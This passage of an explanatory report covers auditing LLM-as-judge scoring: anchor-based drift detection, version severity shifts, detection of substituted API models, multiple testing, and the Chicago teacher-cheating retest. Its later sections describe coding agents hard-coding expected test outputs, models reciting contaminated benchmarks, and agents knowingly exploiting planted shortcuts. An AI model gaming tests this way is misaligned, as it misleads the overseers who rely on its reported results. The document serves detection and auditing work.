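The new version, Gemini 3.5 Flash, raised average scores on four of the five criteria for chatbot answers by 0.02 to 0.07 on a 0-to-1 scale. Detecting such a small change took a median of 498 answers, or about 100 anchor rescorings. In a separate comparison of methods, Li reports a detection rate of 97% for the same change, presumably because two of the 60 alarms came before the change occurred.

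The rule never attributed the new version's effect to the product in these runs, but the product monitor only detects falling scores, so a more lenient judge couldn't have set it off. The stricter prompt is a better test of attribution because it made the chatbot appear to get worse, by instructing the judge to reserve the top score for flawless work and to choose the lower score when unsure. In the 10 runs that the rule got wrong, the product monitor raised an alarm more than 300 answers before the anchors did.

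In half of the 120 runs, the product had also got worse. The rule reports only "judge" when both have changed, and Li counts that verdict as correct. In 53 of the 110 runs with correct verdicts, a company that stopped investigating after the verdict would have missed a real fault. Li recommends treating the verdict as a reason to distrust the product monitor until the company has recalibrated the judge.

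Li also tried a close relative of the CUSUM chart on the same anchor scores, after using 60 streams without changes to set its alarm level. It raised false alarms in 8% of runs and detected the new version in 8%, so it was useless for a change this small.

### Why the anchors must react first

A stricter judge affects both monitors. It lowers the scores of new answers, so the product monitor accumulates evidence of a fault that doesn't exist. If the product monitor reaches its threshold first and the guard window ends before the anchor monitor raises an alarm, the verdict will be wrong.

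Li artificially lowered the judge's scores by 0.25 to see how often the monitor would wrongly attribute the change to the system. With 200 anchors and a rescoring after every five answers, the monitor never returned the verdict "system" when only the judge had changed. With 50 anchors and a rescoring after every 20 answers, it did so in 48 of 60 such runs. The slower monitor still detected a change, but too late to identify the cause. Li varied the number of anchors and the rescoring rate together, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed. The rate probably mattered more, since every rescoring adds a bet, while a larger set mainly makes the anchors more representative.

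Improving the product monitor can make attribution worse. With the stricter prompt and a guard window of 50 answers, increasing the share of answers scored by the strong judge from 10% to 30% raised the rate of wrong "system" verdicts from 7% to 33%. A company that spends more on monitoring its product should therefore also rescore anchors more often.

A longer guard window is the cheapest remedy. Extending it from 50 answers to 300 reduced wrong verdicts from 29 of 120 to 10. The company then has to wait for 300 more answers before it can blame the product, or about two days at 1,000 answers a week. Li's full system costs about two-thirds as much as having the strong judge score every answer, and the anchors account for less than a third of that cost.

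### Checks by subgroup

The overall pass rate can also fall when neither the product nor the judge has changed, because the mix of questions has. If the judge passes a smaller share of answers about refunds than about deliveries, a larger share of questions about refunds will lower the overall pass rate. If the pass rate for each subject has stayed the same, the change in mix explains the fall.

An overall average can also hide a fault in one topic. If a chatbot's pass rate falls by 12 points on a sixth of its questions, the overall rate falls by only 2 points. Li tested a fault limited to one topic and one criterion. A monitor that combined the topics never detected it, whether the strong judge scored 10%, 20% or 30% of the answers. Separate monitors for each topic detected it with the same amount of strong-judge scoring, though not in every run.

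A change in the judge can affect datasets just as unevenly. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, replacing the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge with the 32-billion-parameter version raised accuracy from 46% to 68% on a deliberately tricky set of comparisons, but accuracy on a more general set went from 78% to 77%. No judge was best on all four datasets in the study. The paper recommends reporting results for each dataset separately, because a combined figure would depend on how many items came from each one.

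Li's anchors combine all the topics, so they are slow to detect a judge that has changed only on, say, questions about code. By a rough calculation, separate bets for six topics would detect a change limited to one topic about four times sooner, but would take about eight times as long to detect a change that affects every topic equally. They would be slower there because each topic would get only a sixth of the rescorings, and the alarm threshold would have to rise from 100 to 600 to keep the same false-positive rate. A reasonable compromise is to combine the topics in general and add separate anchors for those where an error would do the most harm.

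### How new versions changed essay scores

Li's new judge version moved scores by at most 7% of the scale. The audit of 12 essay judges found larger changes. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models on the same Portuguese essays, and all five pairs differed in severity by more than chance could explain:

| Older model | Newer model | Change in average score, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
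| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite | Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

The changes had no consistent direction, even within one model family. A school that moved from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 would have seen its average score fall by 133 points, or about three-quarters of a standard deviation, without any student writing worse. Sunkavalli accessed all the models through one hosting platform, so some of each change could come from the platform's software rather than the model.

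Sunkavalli then tested how many anchor essays a school would need to detect such a change. Both versions score the same essays, and the monitor tests whether the average difference is zero. With 20 essays, it had at least an 86% chance of detecting each of the four largest changes. Detecting the 19-point change between the Opus versions took about 100 essays.

Twenty essays are enough because both versions score the same ones. The difference between two versions' scores for the same essay had a standard deviation of 47 to 104 points, so the average of 20 differences has a standard error of 11 to 23 points. If the two versions had scored different sets of 20 essays, the standard error would have been about 43 points, because some essays are much better than others.

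This suggests that Li's anchors could detect a change in the judge faster if each new score were compared with the judge's own earlier score instead of the human rating. The human ratings stay the same, so they aren't needed to detect a change, but they show whether the new version is closer to human standards. Subtracting them also removes some of the variation between items, though subtracting the judge's earlier scores might remove more. Even after the most accurate calibration in the audit, the essay judges typically differed from the human scores by about 154 points on individual essays, much more than two versions of a judge differed from each other. By these figures, using the judge's saved scores could reduce the number of rescorings needed by a factor of 2 to 11, though neither study tested this.

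An operator must save those scores in advance, because the old version may become unavailable. Sunkavalli had each judge rescore 12 fixed essays at intervals during the study. In one check, Sonnet 4 returned no scores because the provider had restricted access to it. Without its earlier scores, no one could have compared it with Sonnet 4.5.

The 20-essay monitor suits a known update, which calls for a single test. A school that ran it every week at the 5% level would get repeated false alarms, as it would with the rolling test. An e-process would be better for continuous monitoring.

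A school that has measured the change can correct for it. Calibrating each Sonnet version on 100 human-scored essays reduced the false 133-point fall to 0.1 points on average, and in 95% of trials the remaining error was under 13 points.

### Detecting a silently replaced model

A model's responses can change while its name stays the same. Providers don't always announce such changes, and sometimes don't know about them. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, recall that bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded Claude's responses for weeks in 2025 before anyone found the cause, and affected 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests at their peak.

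An operator could save a model's answers and compare them with later ones, but a different answer doesn't prove that the model has changed. Small rounding differences in the hardware can change which word an unchanged model picks. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a model answered the same prompt 1,000 times, with randomness turned off, and produced 80 different outputs.

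A two-sample test checks whether two sets of answers could have come from the same distribution. The KS distance needs scores that have an order, and the JS divergence needs the same outputs to occur repeatedly. Long written answers usually meet neither condition. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) instead counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token (a word or part of a word). If answers within each set match at 12 positions on average, and answers from different sets match at 9, the distance is 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. To see whether chance could explain this distance, the analyst shuffles the answers between the two sets many times and recalculates it each time.

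With an average of 10 answers to each of 25 prompts, the test typically had a 77% chance of detecting that someone had compressed a model or added a watermark to its output. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models, at less than a dollar per check. Eleven differed from the versions Meta had published, although a difference doesn't necessarily mean lower quality.

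*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test cheap enough to run every hour. It sends a model the single letter "x" and records the probabilities the model assigns to the most likely next tokens. The test would cost about $0.14 a year for a model priced like GPT-4.1, compared with $146 for Gao and colleagues' test, and it can detect a single step of further training. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 services every hour for more than four months. Those hosted by the provider Fireworks appeared to change about twice a year on average.

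Only 23% of the reachable services on OpenRouter, a popular gateway to AI models, reveal these probabilities. For the rest, the 2026 paper uses prompts for which two tokens are almost equally likely to start the response, so even a tiny change in the model can make one of them far more common. Finding such prompts took fewer than 1,500 requests for most of the services tested.

Tests this sensitive also react to changes that don't matter, such as new hardware. An operator who tested every hour at the 5% level would get more than 400 false alarms a year from a service that never changed. A stricter threshold would reduce these false alarms. After any alarm, the operator should rescore the anchors to see whether the judge's scores have changed.

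Fingerprinting is used to identify which model produced the answers. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 24 services from three unofficial resellers of well-known models by comparing each service's responses to selected questions with those of known models. Eleven of the 24 didn't match the model advertised. Two services sold as "GPT-5" most resembled GLM-4-9B, a much smaller open model.

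In a controlled test with known models, fingerprinting wrongly flagged 3% of honest services and missed 5% of substitutions. Gao and colleagues' test wrongly flagged 4.7% and missed 18.7%. But a matching fingerprint doesn't guarantee normal performance. All three resellers' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the right model, yet they answered about 37% of a set of medical questions correctly, compared with 84% for the official service. The study doesn't establish why.

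Fingerprints can also distinguish models with equal ability. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found 41 pairs of models whose abilities a 40-question test couldn't tell apart. The two models in a pair still scored differently on a median of 1,052 of the roughly 5,000 questions in the full set. The researchers also correctly identified 13 of 14 models by comparing their responses to 500 questions with saved responses. A match shows that a service still behaves like the original model but doesn't prove that it runs the same one, and the researchers didn't test a model trained to imitate another.

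An operator with a trusted copy of the model can make a much stricter check. In Karvonen and colleagues' method, the provider and the checker use the same random seed, the number that determines a model's random choices. More than 98% of their tokens should then be identical. The method detected heavy compression of a model within 300 tokens. Customers of closed models, though, don't have a copy to compare with.

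### Anchors that leak or go out of date

The anchors only work if the judge scores them the same way it scores other items. If the anchors and their human ratings enter a new judge's training data, it may reproduce those ratings while scoring everything else differently. The anchors would then show no change, or even an improvement. The datasets in Li's experiments are public, so a company that used them as anchors would run this risk.

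Sunkavalli looked for leaks by giving models the first 150 words of each essay and checking whether they could continue it word for word. None of the judges tested did so more than expected, but a model can learn from an essay without memorising its text. A better check is to have people label new items of similar difficulty. If the judge agrees with people much more closely on the anchors than on the new items, the anchors have probably leaked. Operators should also keep the anchors private, mix them with ordinary requests, and never use them to adjust the judge's prompt.

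Anchors can also stop resembling current work. If a chatbot starts answering questions about a new product, anchors from last year won't show whether the judge handles those questions well. Human standards may change too. If the company decides that short answers are better than long ones, an unchanged judge will still match its old ratings of the anchors, even though those ratings no longer reflect what the company wants.

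One solution is to keep labelling new work. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a service that writes short explanations for its recommendations. Each week, at least three people rate about 300 of them, with extra weight on recently added titles. The service checks whether the judge's result falls within the range expected from the differences between human raters. If a week's items are unusually hard, people disagree more and the range widens, so the judge isn't penalised for the difficulty. The judge stayed within the range every week during a large online trial. Reviewers still found recurring faults that the judge's scoring criteria didn't cover, and comparing scores could not have revealed them.

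Wider limits also make a real fault in the judge harder to detect in weeks when people disagree. Because the items change every week, a larger gap between the judge and the raters could come from the judge, the raters or the items. An operator therefore needs fresh labels to check whether the judge is good enough for current work, and fixed anchors to check whether it has changed.

An operator can use some of the freshly labelled items to replace old anchors, but should rescore the old ones first. Otherwise, if the judge has already changed, its new severity becomes part of the baseline and the monitor will never detect the change. If the old anchors show no change, the judge can score the new set to set a new baseline, and the betting starts again from 1. Each restart brings another chance of a false alarm. If that chance is capped at 10% for each set of anchors, an operator who replaces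 them every three months should expect up to 0.4 false alarms a year.

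## From an alarm to a finding: combining evidence and retesting

When misconduct is rare, most alarms can be false even if the check is good. Suppose 100 of 10,000 test results are gamed, and a check flags 90% of the gamed results but also 10% of the honest ones. It flags 90 gamed results and 990 honest ones, so only about 8% of the 1,080 flagged results are gamed.

A second check of equal quality helps a great deal, as long as its mistakes have nothing to do with those of the first:

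| Checks a result must fail | Gamed results flagged | Honest results flagged | Share of flagged results that are gamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 90 | 990 | 8% |
| Two | 81 | 99 | 45% |
| Three | 73 | 10 | 88% |

A gamed result fails each check 90% of the time and an honest one 10% of the time, so each failure multiplies the odds of gaming by nine. The odds start at 1 to 99 and rise to 1 to 11 after one failure and 9 to 11 after two. But requiring a result to fail every check misses more gamed results, 19 of the 100 with two checks and 27 with three.

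An auditor with only one check gains more by reducing false positives than by improving detection. If the check caught every gamed result, the share of flagged results that are gamed would rise only from 8% to 9%. If it flagged 1% of honest results instead of 10%, that share would rise to 48%.

### Checks that overlap

The 45% figure assumes that the two checks are independent. Suppose half of the honest results that fail the first check also fail the second, perhaps because both checks tend to flag models with an unusual mix of strengths. Then 495 honest results fail both checks instead of 99, and only 14% of the results that fail both are gamed. If the second check always gives the same result as the first, the share stays at 8%.

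Two person-fit statistics calculated from the same answers will overlap heavily, but a person-fit statistic and a later score on different questions should overlap less. An auditor can measure the overlap on results that are almost certainly honest. If two independent checks each flag 10% of 500 such results, they should have about 5 flagged results in common. If they have 25 in common, the overlap is as bad as in the example.

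### Running many checks

As with calibration bins, false alarms add up if failing any one check is enough to flag a judge. An auditor who tests 20 honest judges at the 5% level has a 64% chance of flagging at least one.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the allowed false-positive rate by the number of tests. With 20 tests, the auditor flags a judge only if its p-value (the chance of a result at least as extreme if nothing is wrong) is 0.25% or less. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%, but misses many real faults.

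Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg proposed a less strict method in 1995, which limits the average share of false alarms among the flagged judges. The auditor chooses that limit, say 10%, and sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. Each p-value has its own threshold. With 20 tests, the thresholds rise in steps of 10%/20, so the first three are 0.5%, 1% and 1.5%. The auditor finds the last p-value that is at or below its threshold, and flags that judge and all those before it.

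Suppose the five smallest p-values are 0.1%, 0.4%, 1.2%, 3% and 4.5%, and the rest are above 10%. Without a correction, the auditor would flag five judges. Bonferroni would flag one, and Benjamini and Hochberg's method would flag three. Their method suits an auditor choosing cases to retest, because the retest will clear some of them. Bonferroni is better when a flag leads directly to an accusation. The 10% guarantee of Benjamini and Hochberg's method holds for independent tests and for some kinds of positively related ones.

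### Cheating teachers in Chicago

The best example of the whole process comes from the Chicago public schools, where low scores on a yearly multiple-choice test could put a school on probation or make a student repeat a grade. In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt (2002) looked for teachers and administrators who had changed or supplied students' answers. They had every answer from students in grades 3 to 7 between 1993 and 2000, covering more than 40,000 classes.

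Their first indicator was a large gain that later vanished. If a teacher alters the answer sheets, scores jump that year, but the students have learned nothing extra and should do poorly the next year. Jacob and Levitt ranked every class by its average gain, from 0 for the smallest to 1 for the largest, and combined two years:

SCORE = (rank of this year's gain)² + (1 − rank of next year's gain)²

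Squaring gives extra weight to extreme ranks.

The second indicator was improbable answers. From students' other scores and their backgrounds, a statistical model predicted how likely each student was to choose each option. Jacob and Levitt then ranked the classes on four measures and added up the squared ranks:

- the least probable block of identical answers that several students gave to consecutive questions
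- how similar the students' answers were overall
- how much that similarity varied between questions
- how often students missed easy questions but got hard ones right, which is a kind of person-fit measure

In one suspicious class, more than half the students gave the same answers to nine questions in a row near the end of the test, where the questions were hard. The class had gained 1.7 school years' worth of points, compared with an average of 0.9, and its scores fell the next year.

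Some honest classes will be extreme on both indicators by chance. Jacob and Levitt therefore estimated the number of cheating classes from the excess:

cheating classes = N_both − N·S·A

N_both is the number of classes above a cutoff on both indicators, and N is the total number of classes. S and A are the shares of honest classes above the cutoff on scores and on answers. The estimate of S used classes whose answers were only slightly more suspicious than average (between the 50th and 75th percentiles), since few of those should be cheating. The estimate of A used classes in the same percentile range on scores. This method allows for a modest correlation between the indicators in honest classes, but assumes that the correlation is no stronger at the extremes.

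If the two indicators were independent in classes that weren't cheating, at most 0.25% of all classes would be honest and still land in the top 5% on both. About 1.1% of classes were above both cutoffs. Under that assumption, at least three-quarters of them were cheating, although the estimate doesn't show which ones.

Depending on the cutoff, Jacob and Levitt estimated that 1.1% to 2.1% of classes cheated on a given subject test, and 3.4% to 5.6% cheated on at least one of the four. They summarise this as at least 4% to 5% of classes a year, or about 200. The yearly figure is less than four times the figure for one test because the same classes often cheated on several.

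Jacob and Levitt also altered answer sheets to see what the method would catch. When they corrected six answers for half of a class, it caught more than half of the cases where the changes were consecutive and more than a third where they were scattered. When they changed three answers for a quarter of the class, it caught less than 4% of cases. It rarely flagged simulated good teachers, except those with gains so large that only about one real class in 1,000 achieves them. When they assigned students to imaginary classes at random, they found no sign of cheating.

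### The retest of 117 classes

None of this proved that the flagged classes had cheated. In 2002 the head of Chicago's schools, Arne Duncan, invited Jacob and Levitt to help choose classes for a retest, which they describe in *Catching Cheating Teachers* (2002). Three to four weeks after the original test, trained district staff gave 117 classes a different version of it and guarded the answer sheets closely. The next year's scores didn't exist yet, so the choice of classes depended only on the current gains and answers.

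The table gives results in points on the test's scale, on which a typical student gains about 15 a year.

| Group | Classes | Original reading gain | Change on reading retest | Change on mathematics retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large gains, suspicious answers | 51 | 28.8 | −16.2 | −10.7 |
| Ordinary gains, suspicious answers | 21 | 16.6 | −8.8 | −10.5 |
| Anonymous accusations | 4 | 26.2 | −6.8 | – |
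| Large gains, normal answers | 17 | 20.6 | +0.5 | −3.3 |
| Chosen at random | 24 | 14.5 (both subjects) | −2.3 (both subjects) | – |

The last two groups make the result convincing. Students knew that the retest didn't count, so they may have tried less hard, but this was also true of the random classes, which lost only 2.3 points. Classes with unusually large gains would also tend to fall back somewhat through regression to the mean. The comparison is fairest in mathematics, where the suspicious classes and the classes with normal answers had first gained almost the same amount (30.0 and 28.8 points), but the suspicious classes lost about three times as much on the retest.

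The method still had false positives, because choosing classes partly for their large gains brings in some whose students really did learn a lot. In mathematics, the most suspicious classes kept a gain of 19.3 points on the retest, compared with an average gain of 16.9 for the whole district.

The retest also showed which measure of suspicious answers best predicted a drop in scores. Classes in the top 1% for missing easy questions while getting hard ones right lost about 10 extra points, as much as the other three measures predicted combined. Identical blocks of answers look more damning but predicted an extra loss of only about 3 points. Jacob and Levitt had weighted all four measures equally. They caution that the retested classes were far more suspicious than usual, so the best weights for the whole district might differ.

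The district then investigated the 29 classes with the largest losses, using visits and an analysis of erasures on the answer sheets. According to Chicago Booth's *The Cheating Curve*, the district disciplined a substantial number of teachers and dismissed some. Education Next's *To Catch a Cheat*, by the same two researchers, reports that cheating seemed to decline in 2003. But cheating would also have seemed to decline if teachers had learned to avoid the known patterns.

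### Visible and hidden tests

AI developers can use the same design by comparing a system's results on tests it could see with its results on tests it couldn't. This is easy with coding agents, because they usually run automated tests while they work and researchers can hold other tests back. An agent that has hard-coded the answers to the visible tests should fail the hidden ones.

Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026), in *EvilGenie*, gave three coding agents 154 hard programming problems and held back 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten. Fourteen solutions passed all the visible tests but failed at least one hidden test. On review, they turned out to be a mixture:

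| What the solution did | Number |
|---|---|
| Gamed the tests, for example by storing the expected answers | 7 |
| Used a shortcut that works only for some inputs | 3 |
| Solved the problem honestly, but too slowly | 3 |
| Solved it honestly, but missed an unusual case | 1 |

Treating every gap as gaming would have wrongly flagged four honest solutions. Each failed only one hidden test, so the size of the gap is useful evidence. Faulty tests had also encouraged the gaming. Five of the seven gamed solutions came from a group of just nine problems whose tests rejected some valid answers or contradicted the instructions.

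The gap missed some cases too. Three shortcuts by Claude Code passed every test, visible and hidden, because the hidden tests came from the same collection as the visible ones and had the same blind spots. Some solutions with stored answers failed even the visible tests, because the agent had stored only a few. *Countdown-Code* (2026) counts gaming only among solutions that pass the visible tests, so that a model too weak to pass any doesn't appear honest. That is sensible for comparing models, but it would leave out these failed attempts.

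Gabor and colleagues found that an AI judge reading the code did better than the hidden tests. On problems with sound tests, GPT-5 wrongly flagged one solution and missed none that they know of, though they didn't check most of the solutions that no method had flagged.

Hidden tests can also be harder than visible ones. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) had agents write 30 large programs, such as databases and compilers. The visible tests checked one feature at a time, and the hidden tests combined the same features. One agent's "compiler", a 2,900-line table of stored outputs, passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. But in a typical database, each command worked alone and failed in combination, so the program passed 100% of the visible tests and 35% of the hidden ones.

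Zhao and colleagues call the whole difference the "reward hacking gap", although they found that deliberate exploits were rare. The gap was larger for weaker models and longer programs, which we would also expect if the agents were simply failing at difficult work. A small gap doesn't prove that a program is correct either, since the hidden tests cover only some of its possible uses.

### Public benchmarks and fresh equivalents

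For a published benchmark, the equivalent of a hidden test is a set of new questions. A model may have seen the public questions in training (contamination) and so score higher on them than on new ones.

The new questions may also just be harder, so the comparison needs a control. *CoEval* (2026) trained a small model to memorise 200 public science questions, after which it scored 100% on those and 74% on new ones. Before the training, it had scored 62.5% and 53% respectively, so the paper attributes only about 16 points of the 26-point gap to memorisation. Using GPT-4o-mini, the paper's clean comparison model, as the control instead would raise that estimate to about 22 points, because its gap was only 3.5 points.

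*VeRA* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 models on public mathematics problems and new versions of the same problems. For each problem, a language model wrote a template, a program that fills it with new values, and a program that calculates the answer. Experts found no errors in the versions they checked, which included every version from the three harder benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Public problems | Fresh versions | Change |
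|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (easy, very widely used) | 94.9% | 95.2% | +0.4 |
| Beyond-AIME (hard, little used) | 58.3% | 57.3% | −1.0 |
| AIME 2025 (hard, widely used) | 79.2% | 72.1% | −7.1 |
| AIME 2024 (hard, widely used for longer) | 84.5% | 70.3% | −14.2 |

Beyond-AIME serves as a control, like the Chicago classes with large gains and normal answers. Its problems are hard and were rewritten in the same way, yet scores barely changed. Relative to that control, the models lost about 13 points on AIME 2024 and half as much on the newer contest. Losses were similar when two other models wrote the templates. Familiarity is the best explanation, although Cheng and colleagues note that confirming contamination would require the training data. An auditor checking a single model should compare it with its peers. All 16 models lost points on AIME 2024, but MiniMax M2 lost 29, twice the average.

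Many published comparisons have no such control. VentureBeat reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 39% on the public coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro and zero on the newer DeepSWE, and suggests that contamination may be part of the reason. But the benchmarks contain different tasks, and DeepSWE may be too hard for a small model.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) uses modified versions of the same 89 coding tasks, which is a closer match. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5% and Kimi K3.1 Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. Without a control, some of the drop could still come from the modified tasks being harder. The paper has stronger evidence that some models can reproduce test questions that weren't in their prompt. Given a few problems from the coding test HumanEval, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base continued with others, including their official solutions and a spelling mistake. Over many runs, it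 reproduced 96% of the test, compared with 9% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base.

The paper then marks every recited question as wrong, which lowers ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks from 85.2% to 68.6%. This probably overcorrects, because the model could have solved some of those questions without having seen them.

Even hidden tests can leak. In the same paper, Kimi K3.1 Pro mentioned what appeared to be rules from a benchmark's hidden tests on 9 of 63 tasks, although its instructions didn't contain them. Its predecessor did so on one task. An AI judge made these counts, and a knowledgeable model might have guessed some of the rules without having seen the tests. But an auditor can't assume that a test is secret just because its owner never meant to publish it.

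### A decision procedure

An operator who gets an alarm can work through five steps. The cheap ones come first, and any of them may explain the alarm.

1. **Rule out a changed mix of tasks.** Recalculate the new pass rate with the old mix. If the judge passes 80% of the chatbot's answers about deliveries and 60% of those about refunds, a growth in refund questions from 10% to 40% would fully explain the fall from 78% to 72%, and the old mix would give 78% again.

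2. **Check for data errors.** Common ones are a shifted answer key, duplicated or missing cases, and a program that misreads answers. The tests themselves may also be too weak. *SWE-ABS* (2026) strengthened the tests for half of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and the scores of the top five agents fell by 14.6 points on average.

3. **Have people rescore a random sample blind.** They shouldn't see the judge's scores or know which cases raised the alarm, and the sample should include cases that didn't. If the judge and the people disagree on a fifth of the items, about 240 items give a four-in-five chance of detecting an excess of 8 points. People may also apply a standard that an automated grader lacks. METR (2026) found that maintainers of software projects would reject many AI-written changes that had passed SWE-bench Verified's automated grader.

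4. **Retest on fresh items.** The new items should match the old ones in difficulty, and other systems should take both sets as controls. With 100 items in each set, an honest model that gets 80% right will show a gap of more than 11 points, in one direction or the other, about 5% of the time. The operator should also close off ways to look up the answers. Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, describes an audit by the coding company Cursor, which found that 63% of Claude Opus 4.8 Max's successful fixes on SWE-bench Pro had retrieved a known solution. Scores fell sharply when Cursor restricted internet access and hid each project's later history. Restricting the internet may also hinder honest work, which is another reason to include controls.

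5. **Choose a remedy.** The right one depends on what the earlier steps found:

| Finding | Remedy |
|---|---|
| The judge is too lenient or severe by a steady amount but still separates good work from bad | Recalibrate it, then check it on new labelled items |
| The judge barely separates good work from bad, or its errors differ a lot between the systems it compares | Replace it, and rescore the anchor set with the new judge |
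| Blind scores agree with the judge, but one system does much worse on fresh items while the controls hold steady | Use the fresh score, and investigate how the system got the old one |

The retest needs a single main comparison, chosen in advance. An operator who tries several and reports the largest gap reintroduces the multiple-testing problem.

### What the scores can't show about intent

Chicago's test scores and answers couldn't show who had cheated, or how. Jacob and Levitt note that a teacher might have altered the answer sheets, told students the answers during the test, or taught them the questions beforehand, and that each could leave the same pattern. An innocent teacher would also look guilty if an administrator had changed the sheets. To learn more, the district needed to examine erasures and make visits.

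Intent is even harder to define for an AI system. A model can recite a benchmark because its developer deliberately trained on the questions, or because the developer collected web pages without checking whether they contained copies, and the scores would be the same either way. In Zhao and colleagues' compiler example, the agent had also written a genuine compiler, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. But the search program that managed the agent's attempts followed an ordinary selection rule and chose the agent's fake compiler, a table of stored outputs, because it passed more of the visible tests.

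Evidence about intent has to come from elsewhere, such as training records, logs of the system's actions and its written reasoning. *BAITBENCH* (2026) examined what AI agents wrote in 681 runs where two AI judges agreed that the agent had exploited a planted shortcut. In 59% of the runs, the agent named the shortcut or questioned whether its method was valid. In most of those, it presented the shortcut as a successful strategy. The agents therefore often recognised what they were using, but they may not have understood that it was forbidden. Agents in the other runs may also have recognised the shortcut, because an agent may not write down everything that affects its choice.
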